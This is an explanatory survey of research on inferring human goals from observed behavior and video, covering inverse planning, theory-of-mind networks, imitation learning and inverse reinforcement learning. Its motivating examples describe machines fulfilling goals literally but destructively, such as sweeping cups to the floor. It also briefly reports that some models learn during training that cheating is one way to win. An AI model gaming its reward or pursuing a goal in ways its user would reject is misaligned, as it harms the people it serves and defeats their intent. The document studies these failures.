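# Inferring human goals from observed behavior and video without language

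## The literal-genie worry and what learning without language means

Goal inference is working out what someone is trying to do from their behavior. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. If they see a man pat his pockets at his own front door, they can tell he is looking for his keys without being told. Psychologists study how infants and adults make these inferences, and since about 2000 computer scientists have tried to build machines that make them from recordings of behavior. One reason is that a robot that could infer a person's goal might learn a job by watching someone do it.

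The other motive is the worry that a machine will fulfill a goal literally but in a way that the person who set it would reject. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* traces the idea through folklore, from Tithonus, who received immortality without youth, to the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetched water until the house flooded. It is an open question whether a machine that learned only by watching people, without any text, could understand human purposes well enough to avoid such results.

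### The burning building

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives a much-cited modern version of this worry. Someone in a wheelchair watches a building burn with their mother inside. They have an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. The device doesn't accept instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and pattern-matching software. The user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, lets the software pick out the rest of her body, and defines the goal as her distance from the center of the building. The farther away she gets, the less likely the device is to reset time.

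The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which increases the distance very quickly. The device also has a Regret Button, and any future in which the user presses it is almost certain to be reset, but a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach it. A future in which nobody presses the button scores well, whatever the reason.

If the user forbids explosions, the mother might instead fall from a second-story window and break her neck. Each added condition rules out one bad outcome but leaves others possible, so the wish grows toward a list of the user's judgments on every possible course of events. Yudkowsky argues that "Get my mother out" sounded safe only because people never consider the plans they would find appalling. He gives a real-world parallel from biology. Some early theorists, thinking only of solutions they would have used themselves, expected animals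 to restrain their breeding if evolution favored groups with small populations. When experimenters enforced that selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objects to reading the story as a forecast that AI systems would fail to understand human values. He says the story was about how much information those values contain, and therefore how much it takes to give a system the right goals. Whether a system can identify what people mean is a separate question from whether it will act on that knowledge, and a system could do well on one and badly on the other.

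### Four cups and a sink

A machine watches a person carry four cups, one at a time, from a table to the sink. Someone then gives the machine the goal "table empty", and it sweeps the cups onto the floor with one pass of its arm.

This differs from ordinary failure, such as the machine's gripper slipping and dropping a cup. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) makes the same distinction for office software, where an assistant that fetches the second quarter's figures when the user asked for the third's has made an ordinary mistake. In the kitchen, the machine did reach the goal it was given, and the problem is how it did so.

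To rule out the sweep and similar actions, the machine's model of the person's purpose must include four things. The most basic is the outcome she wanted. After her last trip, the table is clear of cups, and the cups are in the sink and nearer the window. The video shows all three results, but not which one she wanted. If she wanted clean cups, a helpful machine should fetch a fifth cup from the bookshelf, but if she wanted room to spread out a map, it should leave that cup where it is and move the newspaper.

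The model also has to infer her unstated constraints, the things she wants respected while she pursues the goal but doesn't say or show as part of it. For example, she wants the cups to stay whole, the tea left in one of them to stay off the rug, and the baby to stay asleep. These constraints are hard for an observer to detect because respecting them usually changes nothing. The cups are unbroken before and after, so the recording contains no event that shows she cares about keeping them whole.

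Some of what happens is not part of her purpose. Suppose she drips tea on the floor and overlooks a fifth cup behind a vase. The machine has to separate the result she intended from the side effect and the mistake, or it will learn to drip tea and leave a cup behind the vase. She also foresees and accepts some side effects, such as a wet sleeve. In Yudkowsky's example, the family dog runs for help and a car kills it. The rescue was still worth it, though a rescue in which the dog lives is better. A model of purpose therefore needs something closer to a ranking of outcomes than a list of banned events.

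Last, and probably hardest, the model must support judgments about methods that nobody has used on camera. The machine may have a longer arm than she does, or a tray, or a suction hose. Using the tray is fine and the sweep is not, but the video shows neither. Yudkowsky's point about the rescuer applies here, because if people never consider the terrible plans, their behavior won't show them rejecting those plans.

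The more a machine can do, the more of a person's values such a model has to cover. Yudkowsky writes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," which seems too strong for a kitchen robot. His own classification of genies suggests why, since he puts those that "aren't very powerful or intelligent" in a separate class. A robot arm bolted beside a sink can break dishes and scald someone, but it can't throw anyone out of the solar system, as he imagines a powerful enough genie doing.

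### Why the question returns

Large language models have made the literal-genie worry much weaker. Current models mostly do what users mean, although people dispute what this shows about the models' values. For example, a model asked how to get a grandmother out of a burning house does not suggest blowing up the house. These models learn from text full of people explaining, complaining and forbidding, so much of what people leave unsaid while carrying cups is written down somewhere.

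Learning from language only partly relieves the literal-genie worry. Schneier on Security's 2026 piece still finds what it calls genie behavior in current AI, and some models learn during training that cheating is one way to win. A system trained mainly on video and action may not get even that partial relief, because its data lacks people's commentary. It could see people carry a hundred thousand cups and sweep hardly any, with nobody explaining the difference.

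Several companies are now building systems of roughly this sort. The clearest example is Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), a Paris company chaired by Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. On March 10, 2026, it announced $1.03 billion in funding at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026), published by Cathay Capital, one of its investors. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) gives the same figures and describes the company as less than three months old.

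AMI Labs says that "real intelligence does not start in language. It starts in the world." LeCun argued at a Paris conference that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). The company plans to train models on camera and other sensor data, have them ignore unpredictable details, and use them to plan sequences of actions subject to what it calls safety guardrails.

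As of August 2026, AMI Labs had published some theoretical papers but released no model, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, which puts the median date for a first public product at May 2028. Evidence about what video-trained models learn therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2. The company also doesn't rule out language. Singapore EDB, the city-state's economic development agency, describes AMI's models as "primarily trained with visuals", and FutureSearch notes that the chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, calls his models complementary to language models, which leaves room for a product that uses both.

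A second case comes from a robotics company's self-reported results. LiberAI (2026) trained a robot model called Liber-0 on more than 2.2 million hours of recorded human activity. Video of a hand opening a drawer does not specify how a robot should move its fingers, so the company also had people wear gloves that record hand movements. When the company used only one source for the first stage of training, 10,000 hours of glove recordings gave better results than 2 million hours of web video. Across 60 tasks for which it had no robot demonstrations, Liber-0 succeeded in 36.0% of 600 trials. Its success rate ranged from 63.5% on picking things up and placing them to 10.5% on the hardest group of tasks. These results concern skill rather than goals, since a recording of how someone's fingers closed on a cup does not show what the person wanted with it.

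### Where language can get in

"Without language" is a slippery description, because words can reach a system by at least five routes.

- Training text: the books, web pages and transcripts from which a model learns to predict words. A model that has absorbed a thousand complaints about broken crockery has a constraint on hand before it sees a cup.
- Captions: someone writes "clearing the table" under a clip, and the goal arrives along with the pixels.
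- Human labels: annotators sort clips into categories such as "put down" and "throw away". The system may receive only a category number, but people decided which differences deserved a number, and they decided it in words.
- Instructions: a user says "clear the table", and the system has learned to connect the phrase with a kind of behavior.
- A language model as a component: engineers can have one break a task into steps, score the result, or write down the goal that another part of the system pursues.

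Here, learning without language means that language does not shape the system's model of human goals through any of the five routes. People in the video may talk as long as the learner does not receive their words, and a soundtrack containing speech would count as text. Tests of the system may still use language. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 proposed the 60 tasks in the Liber-0 trials, which did not by itself add language to what the robot had learned. Some systems in the later sections leave at least one route open, and a note marks each exception.

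### States, actions and rewards

Researchers describe the kitchen in terms of states, actions and policies. A state, s, is the situation at one moment, including whatever affects what happens next, such as where each cup is, how full it is, and where the person's hands are. An action, a, is what the agent does in that state, such as gripping a cup or stepping toward the sink. A policy, π(a | s), is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. It covers even states that never occur, so the person's policy includes what she would do if the sink were full.

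A reward function represents what an agent wants by giving states or actions a numerical score. An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of reward function matters. Every plan loses 1 point per second. Sweeping the four cups off takes 2 seconds and breaks them all, stacking them on the floor takes 10 seconds, and carrying them to the sink takes 60. The table below gives each plan's total under three reward functions.

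| Plan | 100 points for an empty table | The same, minus 50 per broken cup | 25 points per cup in the sink, minus 50 per broken cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep onto the floor | 98 | −102 | −202 |
| Stack on the floor | 90 | 90 | −10 |
| Carry to the sink | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The sweep scores highest under the first function. Adding a penalty for breakage rules out the sweep, but then the stack on the floor wins, which is the same failure as the second-story window. Only the last function favors what the person did, and it is still incomplete, because a machine that shoved a toddler aside to save one second would score 41.

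A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will develop, sometimes given an action. Fortune (2026) traces many of today's efforts to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. In the kitchen, a world model takes the current view and a proposed push of the arm, and predicts cups sliding, falling and shattering, but it attaches no score to the shattering. A machine could therefore predict the breakage perfectly and still sweep the cups off the table if its reward function covers only the table. A world model trained on observations of people would also predict their movements and might learn to represent their goals in the process, though experiments would have to establish whether it does.

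The remaining term is the planner, which turns an agent's reward function into its policy, with all the agent's biases and limits. A machine's planner may search the world model's predictions for the plan with the highest total reward. The person plans with a human mind that is perhaps tired and in a hurry. She left the cup behind the vase because of her planner, since nothing in her reward function favored leaving it there. Her four slow trips are evidence that she wanted more than an empty table, because a competent planner with only that goal would have found something quicker than a minute of walking back and forth. This inference depends on assuming that her planner was competent.

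## Inferring goals by inverting a model of planning

Inverse planning turns the reasoning about the four slow trips to the sink into a calculation. An observer who can predict how a person would act under each possible goal can work backward from the person's actions to the goal they probably had. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare this to vision. A graphics program computes an image from a description of a scene, and a viewer recovers the scene from the image. Similarly, planning leads from a goal to actions, and the observer recovers the goal from the actions. Many goals fit any short stretch of behavior, so the observer needs assumptions about which goals are likely and how people pursue them.

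### A cup at a fork

Suppose a person carrying a cup reaches a point where the way to the sink and the way to a shelf divide. The observer starts with a list of possible goals, here the sink and the shelf, and gives each a prior probability, which is how likely it seemed before she moved. The observer also needs a model of her planner that gives the probability of each action under each goal. Bayes' rule combines the two:

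P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × ∏ P(a | s, g)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of goal g given the observed actions. The symbol ∏ means multiplying the probabilities of all the observed actions, each in the state where it happened. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the right side for every goal on the list, then divides each result by their total so that they add up to 1.

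For the planner, much of this research assumes noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, which makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(−β × remaining cost)

The remaining cost is the fewest steps, or the least time or effort, needed to reach the goal if the person begins with action a. β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she moves at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the route with the lowest cost.

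Suppose β = 1 and each goal has a prior probability of 0.5 at the fork. A step toward the sink leaves a cost of 2 if she wants the sink and 4 if she wants the shelf, and a step toward the shelf leaves the reverse. The probability that she steps toward the sink is therefore e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or 0.88, if she wants the sink, and 0.12 if she wants the shelf. Because the priors are equal, the sink's posterior after she takes that step is also 0.88. After a second step toward the sink with the same costs, its posterior is 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²), or 0.98.

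Each step multiplies the odds in favor of the sink by e², or about 7.4, because the costs differ by 2. If the observer assumes a less reliable person, with β = 0.5, the probability of the sink is only 0.73 after one step and 0.88 after two. The prior also affects the result. At the original β, if she puts cups on the shelf nine times out of ten, the probability of the sink is 0.45 after one step toward it and 0.86 after two.

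If she takes one step toward the sink and then one toward the shelf, the two steps cancel and the probability of each goal returns to 0.5, although anyone watching would probably think she had changed her mind.

### Aliens in mazes

Baker and colleagues tested how well calculations of this kind match people's inferences. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a grid of 17 by 9 squares with a wall and three marked goals. The researchers told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The 99 displays differed in the position of one goal, in the dot's path, and in whether the wall had a gap.

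A gap in a wall changed how people interpreted identical movements. When a dot went around a solid wall, participants rated the goals in the two far corners about equally likely. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to the lower corner and the dot still went around, they thought the lower corner much less likely. They treated the unused shortcut as evidence about the dot's goal.

The researchers compared the ratings with four models. One assumes a single fixed goal, as in the calculation at the fork. Another lets the goal change after any step with some probability. A third allows the dot a subgoal, a place to visit on the way to its final goal. The last is a rule of thumb that uses only the latest move and favors whichever goal lies in that direction.

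In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien was pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four example paths by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgments, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Experiment | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoals | Latest move only |
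|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Route from a new start | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did nearly as well as the best planning model in the first experiment, because the latest move revealed the goal on most paths. It did worse than the model on paths whose latest steps were ambiguous, because people still used the dot's earlier moves, which the rule couldn't take into account.

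In the third experiment, some aliens made a detour through the same square from several different starting points, and participants concluded that the aliens wanted to go to that square. Only the subgoal model could represent this. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model treated each detour as a change of goal, so it predicted more changes of goal at arbitrary places.

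Allowing subgoals risks overfitting, because a long enough list of them fits any path. Bayesian inference counters this by giving more complicated goals lower priors, so a subgoal becomes more probable only if it explains a detour that would otherwise be very unlikely. People were likewise more convinced of a subgoal by long detours than by short ones.

No version performed best in all three experiments, and the researchers tuned each model's settings to people's ratings. The correlations also measure agreement with human observers, who may be wrong about what someone wants. These results are good evidence that people reason roughly this way about simple movements, but weaker evidence that the method would identify a person's actual goal in a real kitchen.

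### Mistaken beliefs

The maze models all assume that the dot knows the layout, but a person in a kitchen may not know where everything is. Suppose plates and cups used to share the left-hand cupboard, and someone moved the cups to the right-hand one while the person was out. She comes back and walks to the left-hand cupboard. An observer who assumes that she knows about the move will conclude that she wants a plate, even though she may want a cup.

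To avoid this, the observer can infer the belief and the goal together:

P(b, g | actions) ∝ P(b) × P(g) × ∏ P(a | s, b, g)

Here b is a possible belief about the world, and the planner chooses actions that would make sense if b were true. With equal priors for plates and cups, a one-half chance that she doesn't know about the move, and the probabilities from the fork, her walk to the left implies a 0.64 probability that she wants a plate, 0.32 that she wants a cup and wrongly believes the cups are still there, and 0.04 that she wants a cup and knows where they are. If the observer saw her leave before the move and raises the chance of a false belief to 0.9, plates and cups are almost equally likely.

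Her walk to the left is equally likely whether she wants a plate or is mistakenly looking there for a cup, so it can't distinguish these explanations, but later actions can. If she opens the cupboard, finds only plates and heads to the right, the probability that she wanted a cup rises from 0.36 to 0.81.

Baker and colleagues sketched this extension in 2009 and left the formal version for later. In 2017, Baker and three coauthors published a model that infers beliefs, desires and percepts jointly (described in Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026, *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*). Percepts are what the person could see, which limits what she could know. The extension requires a longer list of hypotheses because it pairs every possible goal with every possible belief.

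### Plans that run out

Noisy rationality treats mistakes as slips in single actions, but people also fail because they didn't plan far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that wants a blue gem in a maze of locked doors. The agent uses its first key to get closer to the gem, without realizing that it has to collect two other keys before that, and can then never reach it. A person watching still understands that the agent wanted the gem.

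The Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) method assumes that an agent plans only part of the way to its goal. The agent considers a limited number of future states, carries out a partial plan that leads to the most promising one it has found, and then plans again from there. The limit varies at random from one round of planning to the next. Such an agent will therefore sometimes walk into a dead end while pursuing its goal.

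The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After each new action, SIPS extends only the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the action. Occasionally it drops unlikely hypotheses and tries replacements, including goals it dropped earlier. This saves much computation because the observer never has to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

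Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (Bayesian IRL). Their version of Bayesian IRL computes a noisily rational policy for each goal before inference starts. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path and the average computing time per step.

| Task | SIPS, correct | Bayesian IRL, correct | SIPS, seconds | Bayesian IRL, seconds |
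|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 67% | 92% | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Doors, keys and gems (3 goals) | 74% | 33% | 0.86 | 154 |
| Stacking blocks into words (5 goals) | 91% | 56% | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Attacks on servers (20 goals) | 87% | 5% | 28.0 | 1,069 |

Bayesian IRL did best by a wide margin on the taxi task, which has only 125 states. On the much larger tasks its calculation failed to finish, so it scored at chance, 33% with three goals and 5% with 20. The table therefore mostly shows that SIPS scales better. When the researchers gave Bayesian IRL an unfair advantage by supplying in advance the states the agents would visit, it ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS on all four tasks at that stage.

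The better argument for partial planning is that SIPS handles backtracking more as people do than Bayesian IRL does. In a pilot study, eight people guessed the agent's goal on ten paths, six of which involved mistakes. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with the advantaged version of Bayesian IRL. On one path the agent headed for one key and then turned back for another, but Bayesian IRL kept favoring the wrong gem, because noisy rationality makes it fairly likely that an agent will undo its own steps. When five people controlled the agent, SIPS was still 79% correct on the gems and 73% on the words. In the kitchen, an observer can therefore treat the cup forgotten behind the vase as a failure of her plan, provided the real mistake resembles the kind in the model.

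### Two hands and gravity

Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, built a planner for a simulated body that handles objects, rather than for a dot moving through a maze. The planner first picks an action such as grasping a block, then works out the arm's movement with small random errors, and then runs a physics simulation to find out what falls. A plan becomes exponentially less probable as the kinetic energy of its movements rises. In one example, a plan that takes especially little energy is to pull out a red block and let the blocks it was holding up fall into their final places.

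The researchers ran three experiments with 60 participants each. In the first, participants saw one or two hands acting on a structure of five blocks and judged which of two final arrangements the person wanted. In other trials they saw the final arrangement and judged which of two actions had come first. The model's correlation with their judgments was 0.88. In the second experiment, participants judged whether someone had rearranged the blocks with one hand or two (0.93), and in the third, how hard an obstacle course would be to cross (0.91).

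In all three experiments, the planner with physics did better than a version without it, simple rules, and OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. In the third experiment, people rated wooden platforms harder to cross than heavier stone ones, and only the version with physics did the same.

Only the first of the three experiments is about goals, and it offered the model two candidates at a time. The model also received the blocks' positions as data, so it didn't have to recognize anything in an image. But its physics is directly relevant to literal fulfillment. If sweeping takes 2 seconds and carrying takes 60, as before, and β is 0.1 per second, a person who only wanted the table empty would carry the cups about 0.3% as often as she would sweep them. An observer can treat carrying as evidence against that goal only if its planner includes the sweep. Otherwise, carrying looks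 like the sensible way to clear a table.

### Networks that learn the inference

In all these systems, engineers wrote the planner by hand. The alternative is to train a neural network on recordings of many agents to learn how behavior relates to goals. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) did this in *Machine Theory of Mind*, training a network called ToMnet on the behavior of artificial agents in simple grid worlds. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others.

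ToMnet learns how to learn about a new agent. According to *Machine Theory of Mind*, the network's weights contain what it has learned about agents in general, and a compact set of numbers, computed from a few observations of a new agent, captures how that agent differs. *ToMCAT* (2025), which adapts ToMnet to predict teammates' behavior, describes a "character" network and a "mental" network that feed a third network, which can predict the agent's next actions, where it will go and which objects it will pick up.

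The 2018 network had no rule for false beliefs, but it learned to predict agents that acted on them. The researchers also trained it to predict the beliefs themselves, which required examples that included the agents' actual beliefs. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) points out that this assumes a rich channel of communication through which the learner can access what others believe. People on video provide no such channel unless they talk about what they think, and the learner would then need to understand language.

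ToMnet's numbers are also hard to interpret. They may mix what an agent wants with what it believes, so a researcher can't change one without changing the other. Doering and colleagues designed a network that represents the two separately. They simulated pedestrians who walk to 24 destinations in six categories, such as getting food or attending class. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences and may wrongly believe that some destinations are closed. The network estimates preferences from ten of a pedestrian's past trips. It estimates beliefs by comparing those trips with five recent ones, because someone who has stopped going to a favorite café may think it has closed. It then predicts the destination from both estimates and the path so far.

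The researchers trained the network on 2,040 trips by 15 simulated pedestrians and compared it with Bayesian inverse planning. When half of the path was visible, the network identified the right destination 36.3% of the time and inverse planning 34.8%. With the whole path visible, the network scored 55.6% and inverse planning 93.1%. Random guessing would score about 4%. Inverse planning did so well at the end because its planner closely matched the rule the pedestrians followed. No such accurate rule is available for real people, so the network's small lead at the halfway point may be more relevant than its large deficit at the end.

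Separating preferences from beliefs let the researchers edit each one. When they replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a typical food-seeker's, the predictions moved toward food. When they marked the true destination as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs, the predicted probability of that destination fell. But the network was poor at detecting false beliefs. Its F1 score for them was 33.3%, where 100% means no missed cases and no false alarms. A version with no belief component predicted destinations about equally well, within one percentage point. Predicting accurately where someone is going is therefore weak evidence that a network has inferred their beliefs.

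Training also required labels for the true preferences, beliefs and goals. The simulator supplied these, but no such labels exist for real recordings. The labels are also one of the routes by which language could still enter.

### The goal that isn't on the list

Every method so far chooses among goals that someone supplied. Bayes' rule cannot add new ones, because a missing goal has in effect a prior of zero, so its posterior is also zero whatever the evidence.

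In the fork example, the inference would be wrong if the person were carrying the cup to a windowsill beyond the sink to water a plant. The observer's list contains only the sink and the shelf, so after two steps the sink would still have a probability of 0.98. That probability is so high only because the list leaves out the windowsill. If the list included it, with the same prior and predicted steps as the sink, the sink and the windowsill would each have a probability of about 0.50.

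When she walks past the sink, the model can only treat the extra steps as noise or, if it allows for this, as a change of mind. A designer could have the system check whether all the listed goals predict her actions badly, or add a catch-all "something else" goal that predicts every direction equally. Either would indicate that the list was missing something, but not that the missing goal involved the plant.

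The third maze experiment shows the effect of this limit. The fixed-goal model had the right final destination on its list but could not represent a stop on the way there, and its predictions were unrelated to what people expected. The more recent systems have the same limit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call it a weakness of SIPS, and Doering and colleagues say that their network doesn't learn goals or beliefs outside its predefined sets.

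One way around this is to generate candidate goals during the inference. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tried this with a game called Block Words, in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer guesses the word. The goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, so each round had between 145 and 807 possible goals.

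Their model proposes words that would complete the letters stacked so far, then applies inverse planning to each proposal. If the agent has put "i" on top of "nk", for example, "pink" is a natural guess. If the agent next puts "t" on top of the "p" block, "pink" would still complete the stacked "ink". But someone spelling "pink" would be unlikely to cover the block they needed, so inverse planning makes the guess much less probable and the model drops it.

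The researchers compared the model's guesses with those of 100 participants, scoring the overlap from 0 to 1. The model scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on how many guesses it kept at once, and did best when it kept two. Inverse planning over every possible word scored 0.31, and proposing words without checking them scored 0.30 to 0.32. One half of the participants scored 0.44 against the other half. These differences are small, but checking helped most clearly in rounds designed so that an obvious completion made no sense given the agent's moves. In those rounds, both people and the full model did considerably better than proposals alone.

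Block Words depends on language. The proposals come from a model of which letters tend to follow which in English, and the priors come from word frequencies in text. That is reasonable for a spelling game, but it means the longer list of goals came from text.

### Goals as programs

For goals other than words, a designer can write each goal as a small program that checks whether a situation satisfies it. SIPS already represents goals as logical conditions such as has(gem), and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested generating goals from a grammar, a set of rules for building larger expressions out of smaller ones. A kitchen grammar with the terms "cup", "in the sink", "broken", "every", "and" and "not" could produce an unlimited number of goals, such as "every cup is in the sink and not broken".

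The grammar can also set the priors by making a goal less probable with each extra clause. Suppose the clause about breakage makes a goal ten times less probable a priori. Suppose also that tossing the cups into the sink takes 8 seconds and breaks them, while carrying them takes 60 seconds. With β at 0.1 per second, someone who only wants the cups in the sink will carry them about 0.5% of the time. Someone who also wants them whole has to carry them. Seeing a person carry the cups therefore favors the longer goal by about 180 to 1, which falls to about 18 to 1 after accounting for its lower prior.

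A goal with an added clause about letting the baby sleep does worse. If there was no quicker and louder way to do the job, she would act the same way with or without that clause in her goal, so the longer goal stays ten times less probable than the shorter one, however many trips she makes.

A grammar can express a goal, but the observer still has to find the right expression among infinitely many, and the grammar needs suitable terms. If it has no term for "asleep", it can't express a goal about the baby's sleep. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues planned to use language models trained on web text to propose a wider range of goals more quickly, and several recent systems do use language models to propose hypotheses.

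That choice shows that coming up with plausible goals remains an unsolved part of the problem. Inverse planning can test a goal against behavior without any words, once someone has put the goal in a form that a planner can use. Text is a convenient source of plausible goals, but perhaps not the only one. The Block Words model relies on knowing which subgoals tend to go together, and the paper mentions boiling a kettle and adding tea as another such pair. A system could in principle learn that pair from video alone, since people do both on camera. Keeping the baby asleep would be harder to learn this way, because it isn't a step that anyone carries out.

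## Learning rewards and policies from demonstrations

Inverse planning needs a set of candidate goals and a planner, both usually supplied by engineers. A machine may need less help if it learns from demonstrations, recorded examples of someone doing a task. In imitation learning, it learns a policy for acting as the person did. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), it looks for a reward function that explains the person's actions. The name comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a machine starts with a reward function and learns by trial and error to earn a high total reward.

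Suppose a machine watches a woman carry cups to the kitchen sink. A policy copied from her gives the machine her next movement, such as a step toward the sink with a cup in hand. An inferred reward function might give it points for cups in the sink. If the machine has a tray, which she never used, the reward function still favors bringing the cups to the sink, but the policy has no example to follow.

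The two aims often overlap, because engineers also use IRL just to imitate behavior better. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the inferred rewards then don't have to match the person's real intentions, as long as the machine behaves well. They do have to match if the purpose is to find out what the person wants.

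### Copying actions

The simplest form of imitation is behavioral cloning. The training data are pairs of states and actions, and training adjusts the policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

maximize ∑ log π(a | s)

A network can be trained to copy a person's recorded actions the same way it would be trained to label photographs, with actions in place of labels. Unlike a labeling mistake, a copying mistake changes what the machine sees next. If the machine sets a cup down half over the edge of the counter, which the person never did, the recording has no example of how to respond, so another mistake becomes more likely.

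Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a copier that errs with probability ε at each step in the situations the expert encounters can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. T is squared because the first mistake can come at any step and can spoil all the steps after it. At ten decisions per second, a minute of carrying cups takes 600 steps. A copier with an error rate of one in 10,000 would average 0.06 mistakes per minute if no mistake led to another, but the bound allows 36. That is a worst case, though the researchers cite problems in which the number of mistakes does grow this way.

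DAgger lets the learner act, asks the expert what she would have done in each state it reached, and retrains it with her answers added to the training data. Mistakes then grow in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task, provided the expert could recover quickly from any single error. But the learner must be able to act in the environment and query the expert, as *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) describes. With recorded video, the learner can't ask the person filmed what she would have done in states she never reached.

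### Misleading cues

A policy trained to copy demonstrations can also predict the recorded actions well while relying on the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light stays off until someone brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard has to use the pedestrian as its cue, and drives better.

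The same researchers cite an experiment in a realistic driving game in which one policy saw the car's recent path and another did not. The policy that saw the path predicted held-out demonstrations better, but when it drove, its distance score was about half the other's and it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. So a policy's accuracy on recorded demonstrations can be a poor guide to how it will behave.

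Information about the recent past often causes such errors. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that rely on the expert's previous action to predict the next one. At ten decisions per second, a person's next movement is nearly always the same as her last, so a policy could predict her movements very well by repeating the previous one, yet fail to put the cup down when the task requires it.

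Suppose she always turns on the tap just before she lets go of a cup. The machine may learn to let go when it hears or sees running water, and if someone has left the tap on, it will drop the cup in the middle of the room. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) attributes cases like this to a hidden common cause. In the driving example, the hazard on the road causes both the braking and the light. In the kitchen, the common cause is her intention to rinse the cup, and a machine would need to infer that intention to know when the tap matters.

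De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can act on any subset of its n inputs, then searching the 2ⁿ subsets for the right one. The subsets can be narrowed down by querying the expert or by acting and measuring the reward, neither of which is possible with recordings alone.

### From behavior to a reward function

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem of extracting a reward function from optimal behavior. They begin with a test that any candidate has to pass, which Oh derives in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the person's action in state s is a*, then for every other action a:

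∑ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ ∑ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here s′ is a possible next state, and V(s′) is the total future reward she can expect from there, with later rewards counting less. Her action passes the test if no alternative would have led to a better future on average.

A reward function that counts only the empty table and the seconds spent fails this test, because sweeping the cups off would have been better than her first trip to the sink. Many reward functions pass, including one that gives zero to everything, since it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell choose among them by favoring rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Standard optimization software can find such a reward function efficiently, but the method is a rule of thumb, since people often choose between options they like about equally.

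### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to match an expert's performance without identifying her reward function. They assume that her reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

In the kitchen, φ₁ might be the number of cups in the sink and φ₂ the number of broken cups. The weights w are unknown, but two policies with the same expected total of every feature over time earn the same expected total reward whatever the weights are, so the machine only has to match her totals.

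The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for reward weights under which the expert outperforms that policy by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to its collection, and looks for new weights under which the expert outperforms every policy so far. It stops when the margin is small enough. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the procedure as a contest between a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the machine's attempts and a learner that tries to pass as the expert. On this reading, the "reward" is whatever currently distinguishes the expert from the machine.

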